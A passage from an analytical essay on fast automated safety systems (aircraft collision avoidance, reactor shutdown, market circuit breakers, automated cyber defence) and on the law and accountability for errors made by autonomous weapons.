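| 21:35:24 | TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb faster. |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet, killing everyone on board. |

The Tupolev's copilot said twice that TCAS was ordering a climb. The first time, the commander answered that the controller was guiding them down, but the controller did not know about the TCAS orders. When the Boeing's crew reported theirs, he was at a second screen ten feet away, dealing with a late arrival. He had also told the Tupolev's crew that the other aircraft was ahead to their right, when it was coming from the left. Maintenance work had disabled his visual collision warning and his telephone lines, so a German controller who saw the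 danger on radar called three times without getting through.

Both crews followed their manuals and training. The Boeing's operator told its pilots to obey TCAS even against a controller's instructions. The Tupolev's manual described the controller's instructions as the most important tool and TCAS as an additional one. The manufacturer of TCAS had described it as a "backup" to air traffic control, which readers could take to mean that the controller had priority. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigation agency, the BFU, traced the contradictions up to the international regulations.

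In January 2001, before the Überlingen collision, a Japan Air Lines jumbo jet had descended on a controller's instruction while its TCAS was ordering a climb, and nearly hit another airliner that was descending on a TCAS order. The jumbo's last-second dive seriously injured nine people. Japanese investigators asked for clearer international rules, but published their recommendations only a few weeks after the Überlingen collision.

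In October 2002 the BFU recommended giving TCAS orders priority over controllers' instructions. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets aviation standards, adopted stronger procedures in March 2003, effective 27 November. Under these procedures, pilots should follow a TCAS order and not manoeuvre against it, and airlines must cover the subject in their manuals and training. A new version of the TCAS software, published in 2008, can reverse an order in more situations. It also replaced "adjust vertical speed, adjust" with "level off, level off", because some pilots had responded to the old wording by moving the wrong way.

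The rule that TCAS orders take priority over a controller's instructions removes the pilots' discretion for about half a minute. The rule makes sense even though a controller normally knows more about the traffic than TCAS does, because TCAS gives the two crews paired orders. A pilot with a good reason to descend cannot tell that the other crew has an order to descend, so even sound individual judgement can cause a collision.

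### Half an hour without operators

A nuclear reactor can shut itself down without human action. Its protection system continually measures quantities such as power, pressure and coolant temperature. If one passes a set limit, the system cuts the current to the magnets that hold the control rods above the core. In a pressurised-water reactor, the most common type, the rods fall in and stop the chain reaction within a few seconds. A loss of electrical power also releases the rods, so many faults in the system shut the reactor down unnecessarily rather than leave it running when it should stop.

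Unnecessary shutdowns lose the owner electricity sales, so designers try to limit them as well. A common design has four separate measuring channels and shuts the reactor down when any two pass the limit. Suppose each channel has a 1% chance of a false alarm and a 1% chance of a miss, and that the channels fail independently:

| Design | Chance of a false shutdown | Chance of a missed shutdown |
|---|---|---|
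| One channel | 1% | 1% |
| Two channels that must agree | 0.01% | 2% |
| Any two of four channels | 0.06% | 0.0004% |

Unlike the second check in the missile example, spare channels reduce both kinds of error. To guard against shared faults, designers keep the channels' wiring apart and use different kinds of measurement. Technicians can also test one channel while the other three protect the reactor.

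After a reactor's chain reaction stops, radioactive material in the fuel keeps producing heat, at first about 6% or 7% of full power, so pumps must start quickly to keep the core cool. Many countries require designers to show that the plant will remain safe through the first minutes of an accident even if the operators do nothing. Germany's nuclear safety standards set this period at 30 minutes. American practice lets designers rely on earlier operator action if they can show that operators would have enough time.

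The 30-minute rule binds designers but does not forbid operators to intervene, which mattered at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979. The reactor shut down within seconds of a fault, and emergency cooling pumps started automatically about two minutes later. But a valve had stuck open, letting coolant escape. An indicator light misled the operators because it showed that the valve had received a signal to close, not that it had closed. Another instrument made it seem that there was too much water. The operators had been trained to avoid overfilling the system, so within five minutes of the fault they shut off one pump and reduced the flow from another, and part of the core melted.

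The operators had used their discretion to override a machine that was responding correctly. Plants afterwards rewrote their emergency instructions, which had required operators to work out which accident was happening before they could find the matching procedure. The new instructions started from instrument readings, such as falling pressure, and stated which readings had to be normal before anyone turned off the emergency pumps. The same approach could help in other kinds of crisis that differ from one case to the next, because people can follow such rules before they understand the cause.

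Automatic shutdown also depends on the shutdown itself being safe. At Chernobyl in 1986, the operators' attempt to shut the reactor down helped to destroy it, because the control rods had graphite sections that briefly raised the power in part of the core as they went in. At Fukushima in 2011, the reactors shut down as designed when the earthquake struck, but the tsunami then knocked out their cooling.

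### The five-second pause

On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings* (2010), by the staffs of the two main US market regulators, the CFTC and SEC, traces the crash to the market for E-minis, futures contracts that follow the S&P 500 share index. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 of them, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time".

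This rule was dangerous because trading volume can rise without any increase in the number of willing buyers. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the first contracts and soon resold them, often to each other. The extra trading caused the fund's program to sell faster. In 14 seconds, the high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The price had already fallen 3% in four minutes, and it fell another 1.7% in those seconds.

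At 2:45:28 the exchange's software stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. As Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues explain in *The Flash Crash*, this safeguard takes effect when a chain of automatic sell orders would push the price outside a fixed range because too few buyers are waiting. During the pause, traders can place, change or cancel orders, but no trades take place. An auction then sets a new starting price. This time the price steadied and soon began to rise.

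Prices might have recovered without the pause, so its effect is hard to prove. But the fund's program had sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause and sold the other 40,000 in the next six minutes, more than twice as fast, while prices were rising. This suggests that the market had mainly lacked buyers and that the pause gave them time to return.

Kirilenko and colleagues also found that the high-frequency traders kept the same pattern of trading during the crash as on the previous three days. The traders' programs did not malfunction, but their strategies no longer worked well together in the market that day.

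Other automatic pauses made matters worse. Many trading firms had programmed their systems to stop after a sharp price move so that staff could check what was happening. When these firms stopped at about the same time, there were almost no buyers for individual shares, and some sold for a penny. Unlike the exchange's pause, which had stopped buyers and sellers together, the firms' separate pauses removed many of the buyers while sell orders remained in the market.

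The exchanges undid much of the damage by cancelling more than 20,000 trades at prices 60% or more away from their 2:40 p.m. levels. An advisory committee later judged that the five-second pause had worked well but might be too short after major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

### A threshold that attracted sellers

A different kind of pause, used in China, is the clearest case of a written rule that appears to have made a crisis worse. On 1 January 2016, after a turbulent year, Chinese regulators introduced a circuit breaker that would halt trading across the whole market for 15 minutes if the main index moved 5% from the previous day's close, and for the rest of the day if it moved 7%.

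Jian, Zhu and colleagues, in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, give the times at which it operated:

| | 4 January | 7 January |
|---|---|---|
| 5% fall, 15-minute halt | 1:12 p.m. | 9:42 a.m. |
| 7% fall, market closes for the day | 1:33 p.m. | 9:58 a.m. |

On 7 January the market opened at 9:30, and investors had only about 13 minutes of trading all day. After the 15-minute halt, the index took roughly one more minute to reach 7%. The regulators suspended the rule the next day.

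A known threshold for halting trading can speed up selling because investors don't want to be trapped. An investor who planned to sell gradually through the afternoon has a reason to sell everything now if trading may halt in ten minutes. When many people do this, the price reaches the threshold sooner, which economists call the magnet effect. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) model a related mechanism mathematically in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*. Nobody can sell in response to bad news during a halt, so shares become riskier to hold as a halt approaches, and their price has to fall further before anyone will buy them.

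Jian and colleagues tested for the effect with second-by-second records of Chinese index futures. As the index approached the circuit breaker's threshold, sudden price jumps became more likely, especially downward ones, but a further fall did not, and ordinary volatility stayed about the same. Traders also demanded more immediate trades, while the supply of orders to trade against did not grow. In a comparison period when the index moved far enough to trigger the breaker but none was in place, distance from the same threshold made no significant difference to jumps.

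However, the breaker operated on only two days, when China's currency was also weakening and a ban on share sales by large investors was due to expire on 8 January. Earlier research on the magnet effect is divided. But the comparison period and the speed of the second closure support the view that the rule contributed. Kim, Suardi and Zhao, in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, also found that the halts failed to steady the market and delayed price adjustments to news.

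The magnet effect also appears outside China. Chen and colleagues found that volatility and trading in American E-minis from 2013 to 2020 rose as the market neared its circuit breaker, as their model predicts. The American thresholds are farther apart, with 15-minute halts after falls of 7% and 13% and a closure after 20%. China's two thresholds were so close together that after the first halt, everyone could expect the second.

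In Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, Chen advises regulators to set wider thresholds in more volatile markets and to look for direct signs of disorder instead of relying on price alone. The five-second E-mini pause is closer to what Chen recommends because it responds to a shortage of buyers. It is also too short for investors to worry much about being unable to sell.

South Korea's exchange halts trading for 20 minutes when its main index falls 8%. This had happened only six times before 2026, but it happened five more times by late June of that year, according to Herald Business' *5 of 11 all-time circuit breakers triggered in 2026 alone* (2026). The seventh halt of the year came on 13 July, and The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026) reported another on 28 July. The threshold may be too tight for such a volatile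 market, but the number of halts alone does not show whether they sped up the selling or limited it.

### How fast must a network react?

Computer networks are attacked every day, and some security specialists argue that people can no longer respond in time. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief gives the example of software that can find a flaw and write a repair, which then waits for a person to approve it. The article argues that this wait can let the attacker win if the attacker's software needs only minutes to exploit the flaw. It limits the argument to particular kinds of decision and says people should keep making most others.

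The Zero Day Clock tracks the average time from the disclosure of a software flaw to the first observed attack. That average fell below one year in about 2021, one month in 2025 and one day in 2026. Other measures give a more mixed picture. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) measures from the release of a patch and estimates that attacks in 2025 began an average of seven days before it. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that in 2018 they began 63 days after it. Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (2026) reports that the median time from a flaw's publication to its appearance on the US government's list of exploited flaws fell from 8.5 days to 5.

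The security firm VulnCheck reports a much longer median time to exploitation, which fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*. VulnCheck's *state of exploitation 1h 2026* (2026) shows that the share of exploited flaws that attackers were using on or before the day of publication fell from 28.9% to 23.4% over the same period. All these figures cover only flaws known to have been exploited, which are a small minority.

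Judging by VulnCheck's figures, faster patching would help in only some cases. For about 23% of the exploited flaws, attacks had begun by the time the flaw was published, so patching faster after publication could not have prevented the first attacks. For half of the exploited flaws, attacks began more than 80 days after publication, so a day of human review would have made little difference. Speed matters most for the remaining 27% or so.

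The case for automated reaction is stronger once an attacker is inside a network. Help Net Security reports that intruders now pass their access to a second group in 22 seconds, too quickly for an analyst to read an alert and call a manager. To stop the second group at that point, a defender needs software that can disconnect the affected computer by itself.

### An update sent to everyone

On 19 July 2024, a fast defence against cyberattacks caused widespread damage itself. The security company CrowdStrike makes software that runs deep inside Windows, where it can block attacks but where an error can crash the whole computer. At 04:09 UTC, the company sent customers a small file to help the software recognise a new method of attack. The file used 21 inputs, but the software supplied only 20, and computers crashed when it tried to read the missing one. Microsoft estimated that the fault affected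 8.5 million machines. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed treatment.

CrowdStrike released new versions of its main program in stages, and customers could delay them. It sent files about new threats to everyone at once to keep up with attackers. An automatic checker should have caught the mismatch, but it was also faulty.

CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty file after 78 minutes, but this did not repair the machines that had already crashed. Many of them crashed again each time they started, before they could download the corrected file, so staff had to go to many of them in person.

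If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to 1% of the affected machines and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The other customers would have waited an hour for the new protection, which matters little unless an attack is already spreading. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged releases for these files too and given customers more control over when they receive them.

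In October 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and Australia's cyber security centre published *Safe Software Deployment*. It advises companies to try an update on their own systems, send it to a small group of customers, and then gradually release it to more.

### Permission to do what people can undo

Network defenders can react within seconds if they authorise particular responses in advance. In its 2012 *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) advised that decisions such as disconnecting a computer are much easier when an organisation has already settled its strategy. It recommended that staff consider how much service they would lose, whether they need to preserve evidence and how long the measure will last (for example, they might remove an emergency workaround after four hours).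 NIST replaced the guide in 2025, but examples accompanying its current framework include automatic responses, such as moving an infected computer to a separate part of the network for repair.

CISA has also sponsored a trial in which state and local governments automatically blocked "low-regret" threats, where a mistaken block would do little harm. The examples in this guidance are consistent with a general rule that software may take only reversible actions, though none of the guidance states one. Under such a rule, an organisation could let software isolate an office laptop or block an internet address for an hour, but require a person to approve wiping a disk.

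The same action may be easy to reverse in one place and not in another. An office worker can wait for a laptop to come back online, but a hospital patient may not be able to wait for the computer that controls a treatment. The pre-authorisation therefore has to specify the machines as well as the action.

Attackers can use an automatic defence against its owner. If a system locks an account after five wrong passwords, anyone who knows the username can lock its user out. NIST's 2012 guide describes malicious software that regularly contacts another computer and destroys the data on its host if it gets no reply. Disconnecting the machine, normally a cautious step, would trigger the damage.

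### Conditions that are harder to meet in war

Aviation can set a clear order of priority because every airline accepts the same rules and both crews want to avoid a collision. An armed force can set a similar order among its own units, but rivals can do so only by agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union did this for some encounters between their ships and aircraft in the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972. Such an agreement is most useful before fighting starts, while both sides still want to prevent it.

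Reversible actions are also rarer in war. An airliner that climbs 500 feet needlessly can descend again, and a reactor can restart, but nobody can undo the damage once an interceptor has hit an airliner. Armed forces can cancel an alert, as they did after the false nuclear warnings, but by then the opponent may have responded to it.

Testing is the third difficulty. Reactor technicians can check a shutdown channel against known limits, and network defenders learn from attacks every day. Air-defence crews can also practise often, but their exercises cannot fully reproduce an enemy that hides its methods until war. Of the four civilian fields, network defence most resembles war because its opponents adapt, and its automatic responses are also the easiest to exploit.

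Some writers would like to adapt the market's circuit breaker for war, although no authority can halt both sides in a conflict. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war* proposes a treaty that would build a circuit breaker into every country's military AI. If a measure of escalation, based on factors such as the number of combatants and fronts, rose too quickly, the systems would pause or scale back attacks but continue surveillance. The article acknowledges that an aggressor might gain by staying below the threshold.

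A commander who expected a pause within minutes would have a reason to seize ground or fire missiles before it began, just as investors in China hurried to sell before the circuit breaker halted trading. A very short pause would weaken this incentive, as it probably does in the E-mini market. But the five-second pause in that market helped because traders' programs could place new orders in that time, and political leaders would need far longer to find out what had happened and agree to stop.

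## Legal rules and accountability for automated errors

The law of armed conflict binds both countries in a war, even though they have no common authority that can halt the fighting. It already applies to autonomous weapons, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out. The harder questions are how a machine could follow that law and who should be held responsible when a machine makes an error.

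### What software can check

The law of armed conflict imposes three main duties on an attacker. Distinction means attacking only fighters and military objects. Proportionality rules out an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Precautions means taking feasible steps to verify the target, limit the harm and call off the attack if the facts change. Software can check parts of each duty:

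| Duty | What software can check | What a person must judge |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Whether a site is on the no-strike list, or a radar signal matches a known weapon | Whether the list is right, or a person is trying to surrender |
| Proportionality | Whether the estimated civilian deaths exceed a set number | Whether the military gain justifies those deaths |
| Precautions | How old the latest image is, or whether a second source agrees | Whether there was time to find out more |

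A numerical limit on civilian deaths usually determines who must decide on a strike, not whether the strike is proportionate. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American commanders needed the defence secretary's approval for any air strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians. The New York Times reported that July that they had requested more than 50 such strikes and received approval for all of them. A computer could have applied the limit perfectly without helping anyone decide whether 30 deaths were excessive.

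In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026), Filler concludes that nobody can fully encode proportionality. Filler's example is a religious site, where an algorithm may estimate the physical damage but cannot evaluate the cultural or spiritual injury.

The law also sets a default for doubtful cases, and that default is easy to program. Under Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that the United States has not ratified, an attacker who is in doubt must presume that a person is a civilian and that a school is not being used for military purposes. The Pentagon's law of war manual adopted a similar presumption in 2023. Air-defence crews have often assumed the opposite. The crew of the Vincennes had classed the airliner as "assumed hostile", and the Tornado's missing transponder reply counted against it. Presuming that an aircraft is hostile is easier to defend when a missile may be seconds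 away than when an aircraft is still minutes away.

### "Appropriate levels" of judgement

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Developers must test each weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and the people responsible for it must be able to audit its technology and data sources. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must do so again before forces receive it.

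The Pentagon exempts some automatic defences, such as fast missile defence, from these senior approvals. The exemption covers weapons that protect bases and crewed ships or vehicles from sudden or massed attacks, if an operator supervises them and they fire at objects rather than people.

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) quotes a 2018 American paper that describes the word "appropriate" as "a flexible term" whose meaning can differ between weapons, and even between functions of the same weapon. Judgement can mean deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, without controlling it by hand. A commander could comply by approving every strike or by sending a weapon to search an area for hours. Unlike the proposed five-second pause, the directive sets no minimum time for considering a target. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the senior review if there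 is an urgent military need.

The directive excludes systems that are not weapons, so it appears not to cover software that only recommends targets, such as Maven. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the whole process from finding a target to striking it as a weapon system. Software that shapes a commander's choices would then fall under the same rules as the missile.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth about the risks of a rapid revision that shortened testing or limited commanders' judgement. The deadline passed on 3 September, and no revised text appears to have become public by early December. The Pentagon must notify Congress's defence committees of any change within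 30 days, so legislators could learn of a revision before the public does.

Written guidance also has limited effect if nobody checks whether people follow it. In October 2026 the GAO published a survey of officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements did not match the department's 2021 principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system in use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The office that teaches those principles had filled three of its ten posts. Ten projects are too few to represent the department, and some were at an early stage, but the directive depends on the kind of monitoring that three of these officials could not confirm.

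The NDTV article quotes a Pentagon official as saying that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". That commitment goes further than the directive, but a press statement is easier to abandon than a written requirement.

### Britain, NATO and Geneva

British defence officials are considering whether to drop the requirement that humans always choose targets, according to Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026). One said, "our adversaries won’t care about having a human in the loop". Other NATO countries are debating similar changes. In Ukraine, drones increasingly choose their own targets when Russian jamming cuts the link to their operators.

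Jamming is a better reason to change the approval rule than the enemy's indifference to it. If a drone needs approval for each target, an enemy can disable it by blocking the radio signal. But a government could address this without giving up approval everywhere. It could let a drone that loses contact continue only within a set area and time, and only against objects such as tanks. Britain has ratified Additional Protocol I, so it would still have the duties of distinction, proportionality and precautions whatever it decided about approval.

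An international rule is at least two years away. On 21 November 2026, the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers, agreed in Geneva to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that a group of government experts will draft it and recommend whether it should be binding. Most countries wanted a binding agreement, but the United States and Russia opposed one. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference chose "develop".

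The experts had already agreed on possible elements of an instrument. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) had called for a one-year mandate to turn these into a treaty and blamed earlier delays on states that exploited the convention's consensus rule. That rule still applies. The major powers also showed little sign of agreement earlier in the year. Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* notes that only 35 of 85 countries signed the declaration of the third summit on responsible military AI, and the United States, China, Russia and Israel all declined.

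The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict the rest. Such a ban would probably leave most automatic missile defences in service, since they fire at objects and do so predictably. It would affect drones that search for soldiers much more.

### The argument that nobody is responsible

Some philosophers object to autonomous weapons because they could kill people unlawfully without anyone being to blame. Andreas Matthias described this "responsibility gap" for learning machines in 2004, and Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in 2007. For fast automated reactions, it goes roughly like this:

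1. It is fair to blame people only for what they could control or foresee.
2. The machine acts too fast for its operator to control the attack.
3. Its programmers and commanders cannot foresee what it will do.
4. Punishing a machine makes no sense.
5. Therefore nobody can fairly take the blame.

The second premise is true only of the last few seconds. Before that, a commander decided where to use the weapon, for how long and against what, and could have chosen not to use it.

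The third premise does not distinguish a particular error from a kind of error. Anyone who has read a weapon's test results may know that it sometimes mistakes buses for military lorries, even if nobody can predict that it will hit a certain bus on a certain day. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) make this point about AI agents in general. They argue that foreseeing the kind of harm is enough in the law of negligence, so an agent's unpredictability is part of the risk that its owner accepts.

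Criminal liability is harder to establish. A conviction for a war crime usually requires intent or knowledge, so a commander who honestly expected a weapon to work may have committed no crime when it kills civilians. Commanders can also be guilty of failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes, but this rule doesn't cover a machine's errors because a machine does not commit crimes. This leaves an accountability gap in some criminal cases, but states are still responsible under international law for what their armed forces do, even if no individual is guilty.

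Israel reportedly knew that about 10% of Lavender's identifications were wrong. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) argue in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* that Israel therefore accepted the "virtual certainty" of attacking people it had no right to attack. On their argument, individuals could be criminally liable, which would narrow the gap in criminal accountability too.

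However, knowing that some errors are certain is a poor test by itself, because that certainty depends on the number of targets. A system that was right 99.9% of the time would still misidentify about 37 people in a list of 37,000. By that test, using almost any weapon on a large scale would be criminal. A more useful test is whether commanders could have removed more of the errors by taking feasible precautions. If 20-second reviews left in mistakes that a half-hour review would have caught, the short review is better evidence of fault than the error rate.

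### Blame for the nearest person

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the human operator of an automated system can absorb the blame for its failures, which protects the system and the company behind it. She compared this to the way a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her examples included the operators at Three Mile Island and the safety driver of an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, and prosecutors did not charge Uber.

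In her account, an institution gives a machine most of the control but keeps a person formally in charge. When the machine fails, that person has too little time or information to prevent the harm. Investigators then look for the last person who could have acted, and rules that hold the operator responsible assign responsibility to the same person. This is the opposite of a responsibility gap, because somebody takes the blame, though perhaps not the person who had the most control.

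Fear of blame can also change what operators do. Amoroso and colleagues point out that an operator who wrongly overrides a machine will be blamed personally, while one who accepts its advice can blame the AI. Operators who care about their careers will therefore tend to agree with the machine, even if their institution says it values independent judgement.

Officials who approve equipment face similar incentives. ExecutiveGov reports that the September 2026 counter-drone memo requires anyone who rejects a request to give a signed explanation. This makes unnecessary delay easier to trace to a person. But if approvals need no equivalent explanation, officials will find it safer to approve requests.

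### Responsibility before the attack

Filler argues that any accountability gap results from an institution's deliberate or negligent choice, not from the nature of AI. Commanders who authorise a weapon remain responsible for what it does, just as a ship's captain is responsible for a collision that happens while the captain is asleep. Developers are responsible for design flaws they could have foreseen, operators for how they use the system, and states for the laws and institutions that govern it. A commander who cannot explain when a system is reliable should not delegate lethal decisions to it.

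Michael Santoro, a professor of management, also looks to earlier decisions but is more willing to let the machine decide individual cases. In a 2026 essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, he imagines soldiers who know little about a threat except that intelligence has linked it to a white van. Most white vans are harmless, so the soldiers have to rely on clues such as a van's movements and whether it behaves differently from other local traffic.

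Santoro argues that if these clues are regular enough to guide a soldier, a programmer can build them into a model. If they aren't, a tired and frightened soldier's intuition is no safer than the model's judgment. Santoro concludes that the armed forces should decide in advance how to balance missed threats against attacks on harmless vans, and that operators should watch for signs that the whole system is failing instead of second-guessing each decision.

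Suppose 1,000 white vans pass in a month and five carry explosives. With a cautious setting, the system attacks two of the five and three harmless vans, while with a looser setting it attacks four of the five and 40 harmless vans. The looser setting therefore stops two more bombs but destroys 37 more harmless vans. That choice is too serious to leave to whichever soldier is on duty, which is a good argument for making it earlier and at a higher level.

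The law, however, requires commanders to resolve doubts in favour of civilians. At the looser setting, only one in eleven of the vans attacked carries explosives, and a commander who knew this could hardly claim to have met that requirement. Attacks at the cautious setting, where the figure is two in five, would also be hard to justify. The lawful course may be to use the model only to choose which vans to stop and search.

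Santoro's argument also leaves out searching. A soldier's advantage may lie in finding new information, such as by signalling to the driver or asking another patrol, rather than in interpreting the same clues better. Santoro's case against human overrides is strongest when the operator has no information that the system lacks, as he acknowledges. During the 1983 Soviet alarm, Petrov had reason to doubt the satellite system because he knew it was new, and the system could not take that into account.

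### Unwritten criteria and loose rules

A learned system is harder to fit into either account, because nobody wrote down its criteria for choosing a target. Filler argues that forces should not use a system they cannot reliably understand in the setting where they plan to use it, and that a simpler, more predictable one may be better. This preserves responsibility but could rule out many modern systems, depending on how much understanding he requires.

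Santoro's approach requires less. A designer can measure how often a learned system makes each kind of error and adjust the threshold without knowing which features the system relies on. A commander can then answer for using a system with that record. But the record is reliable only in conditions like the test's. Filler describes software trained in cities that flags ordinary rural behaviour as hostile, and he blames the person who relied on its certificate without considering the new setting. An inquiry might therefore establish why a commander used the system in that village but be unable to tell a victim's family why the system flagged their van.

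Graded responsibility can also disappear when divided among many people. Santoro would judge an engineer who followed established procedures more leniently than one who ignored known faults, just as military justice already distinguishes mistakes from negligence. But suppose the engineer, the buyer, the tester and the commander all followed procedure, and the procedure allowed a high error rate. Each would have a good excuse, and nobody would answer for the deaths those errors caused. To prevent this, one named person would have to sign the decision to accept that error rate and explain it afterwards.

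A very loose rule has the same effect without any AI. If soldiers may fire at anything they haven't identified as friendly, they can kill civilians and still have followed the rule. Filler argues that following procedure is no substitute for judgement, so it would not excuse them. That moral standard is sound, but it is hard on a soldier who had 30 seconds to decide and a rule that permitted the shot. Much of the responsibility should lie with whoever wrote the rule, and Santoro's approach makes that person easier to identify, as long as the armed forces record who approved it.

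A powerful customer can also weaken the developer's part in the chain of accountability. The White House memorandum requires that no company be able to disable an AI system that American forces depend on, or significantly modify it without the government's approval. This protects soldiers from losing a tool during a mission, but it also means a developer who discovers a dangerous fault after delivery may have to persuade the government to act.

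### Who answered for past mistakes

The accidents in the table show how institutions have treated people after fast decisions went wrong, although none involved a modern machine-learning system. The published findings on the two Patriot cases record no punishment, but secret or minor penalties are possible.

| Incident | Consequences for individuals | Payments |
|---|---|---|
| Stark, 1987 | Captain and tactical action officer received reprimands and left the Navy | Iraq paid $27.3 million for the 37 deaths |
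| Vincennes, 1988 | None punished, and the captain later received a medal | United States paid $61.8 million for 248 Iranian victims |
| Tornado, 2003 | None known | None known |
| F/A-18, 2003 | None known | None known |
| Flight 752, 2020 | Missile unit's commander sentenced to 13 years, nine others to between one and three | Iran offered $150,000 per victim |
| Hawaii alert, 2018 | Officer who sent it dismissed, head of agency resigned | None known |

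The Navy punished the captain who failed to defend his ship but not Captain Rogers of the Vincennes, who shot down an airliner. One of the senior officers who reviewed the Vincennes report recommended a letter of censure for the ship's air-warfare coordinator, but Defence Secretary Frank Carlucci decided against it. In 1990 Rogers received the Legion of Merit for his whole period in command. The two inquiries reached different findings about the captains' conduct, so the contrast doesn't prove that the Navy cared more about one error than the other. But another captain could reasonably have concluded that firing was safer for his career.

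The United States settled with Iran in 1996 without admitting liability. Relatives had also sued the government and the companies that built Aegis, but an American appeals court dismissed both claims in *Koohi v. United States* (1992). The law protects the government from lawsuits over combat, and the court extended that protection to its suppliers. A 1950 Supreme Court ruling also generally bars families of American service members, such as the F/A-18 pilot killed in 2003, from suing the government over deaths connected with military service. Lawmakers and judges thus created gaps in accountability long before weapons used machine learning, which supports Filler's claim that institutions choose these gaps.

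Filler's example of a sleeping captain also resembles a real case. In June 2017 the captain of the destroyer USS Fitzgerald was in his cabin when the ship collided with a container ship, killing seven sailors. The Navy removed him from command. After a second destroyer collided with a ship that August, it also removed the admiral in charge of the Seventh Fleet, to which both destroyers belonged. The Navy has therefore held people well above the watch officer responsible, but it did not apply the same standard to Rogers, who was awake and gave the order.

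Elish's theory that the nearest person takes the blame fits the punishments after flight 752 and the Hawaii alert better than those after the Vincennes disaster. An Iranian military court gave by far the longest sentence to the commander of the unit that fired. Victims' families objected that the trial had spared the senior officials who left the airspace open. Hawaii dismissed the officer who sent the alert, but the head of the agency lost his job too. In the Vincennes case, the Navy protected everyone from the operators to the captain, which suggests that an institution may blame nobody when it sees a mistake as an unavoidable part of combat.

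Courts in other countries can pursue accountability after the responsible state stops doing so. In 2022 an Ontario judge awarded 107 million Canadian dollars to the families of six people killed on flight 752, after finding that the attack was probably intentional. This finding went further than the Canadian forensic team's, and Iran did not defend the case. Canada, Britain, Sweden and Ukraine brought a separate case against Iran at the International Court of Justice in 2023.

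### What the records proved

Filler separates traceability, the ability to reconstruct what a system did, from accountability, which requires a person to answer for it. The Vincennes case shows traceability without much accountability. The Aegis recordings disproved the crew's account of a diving aircraft, but nobody was punished.

Written rules also gave investigators a standard to compare with what people did. After flight 752 was shot down, the comparison pointed to the operator, who had fired without approval. In Hawaii, it also pointed to the people who had prepared the drill, because their checklist had no step for withdrawing an alert. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had obeyed the rules, and British investigators faulted the rules themselves.

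Someone who breaks a written rule is easier to blame than someone who writes a bad one, because investigators can compare what an operator did with what the procedure required. If the operator followed a bad rule, that comparison shows no breach, so an inquiry has to ask who approved the rule, what they knew and which alternatives they rejected. Armed forces would need to keep records of those decisions as carefully as they keep radar recordings.

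For a learned system, investigators would also need the exact version of the software, its settings and the sensor data it received. They could then rerun the event, changing one input at a time to find out which ones affected the decision, even if nobody had written down the criteria. Without such records, they may not even be able to tell whether AI played a part, as happened after the 2024 strikes in Iraq.
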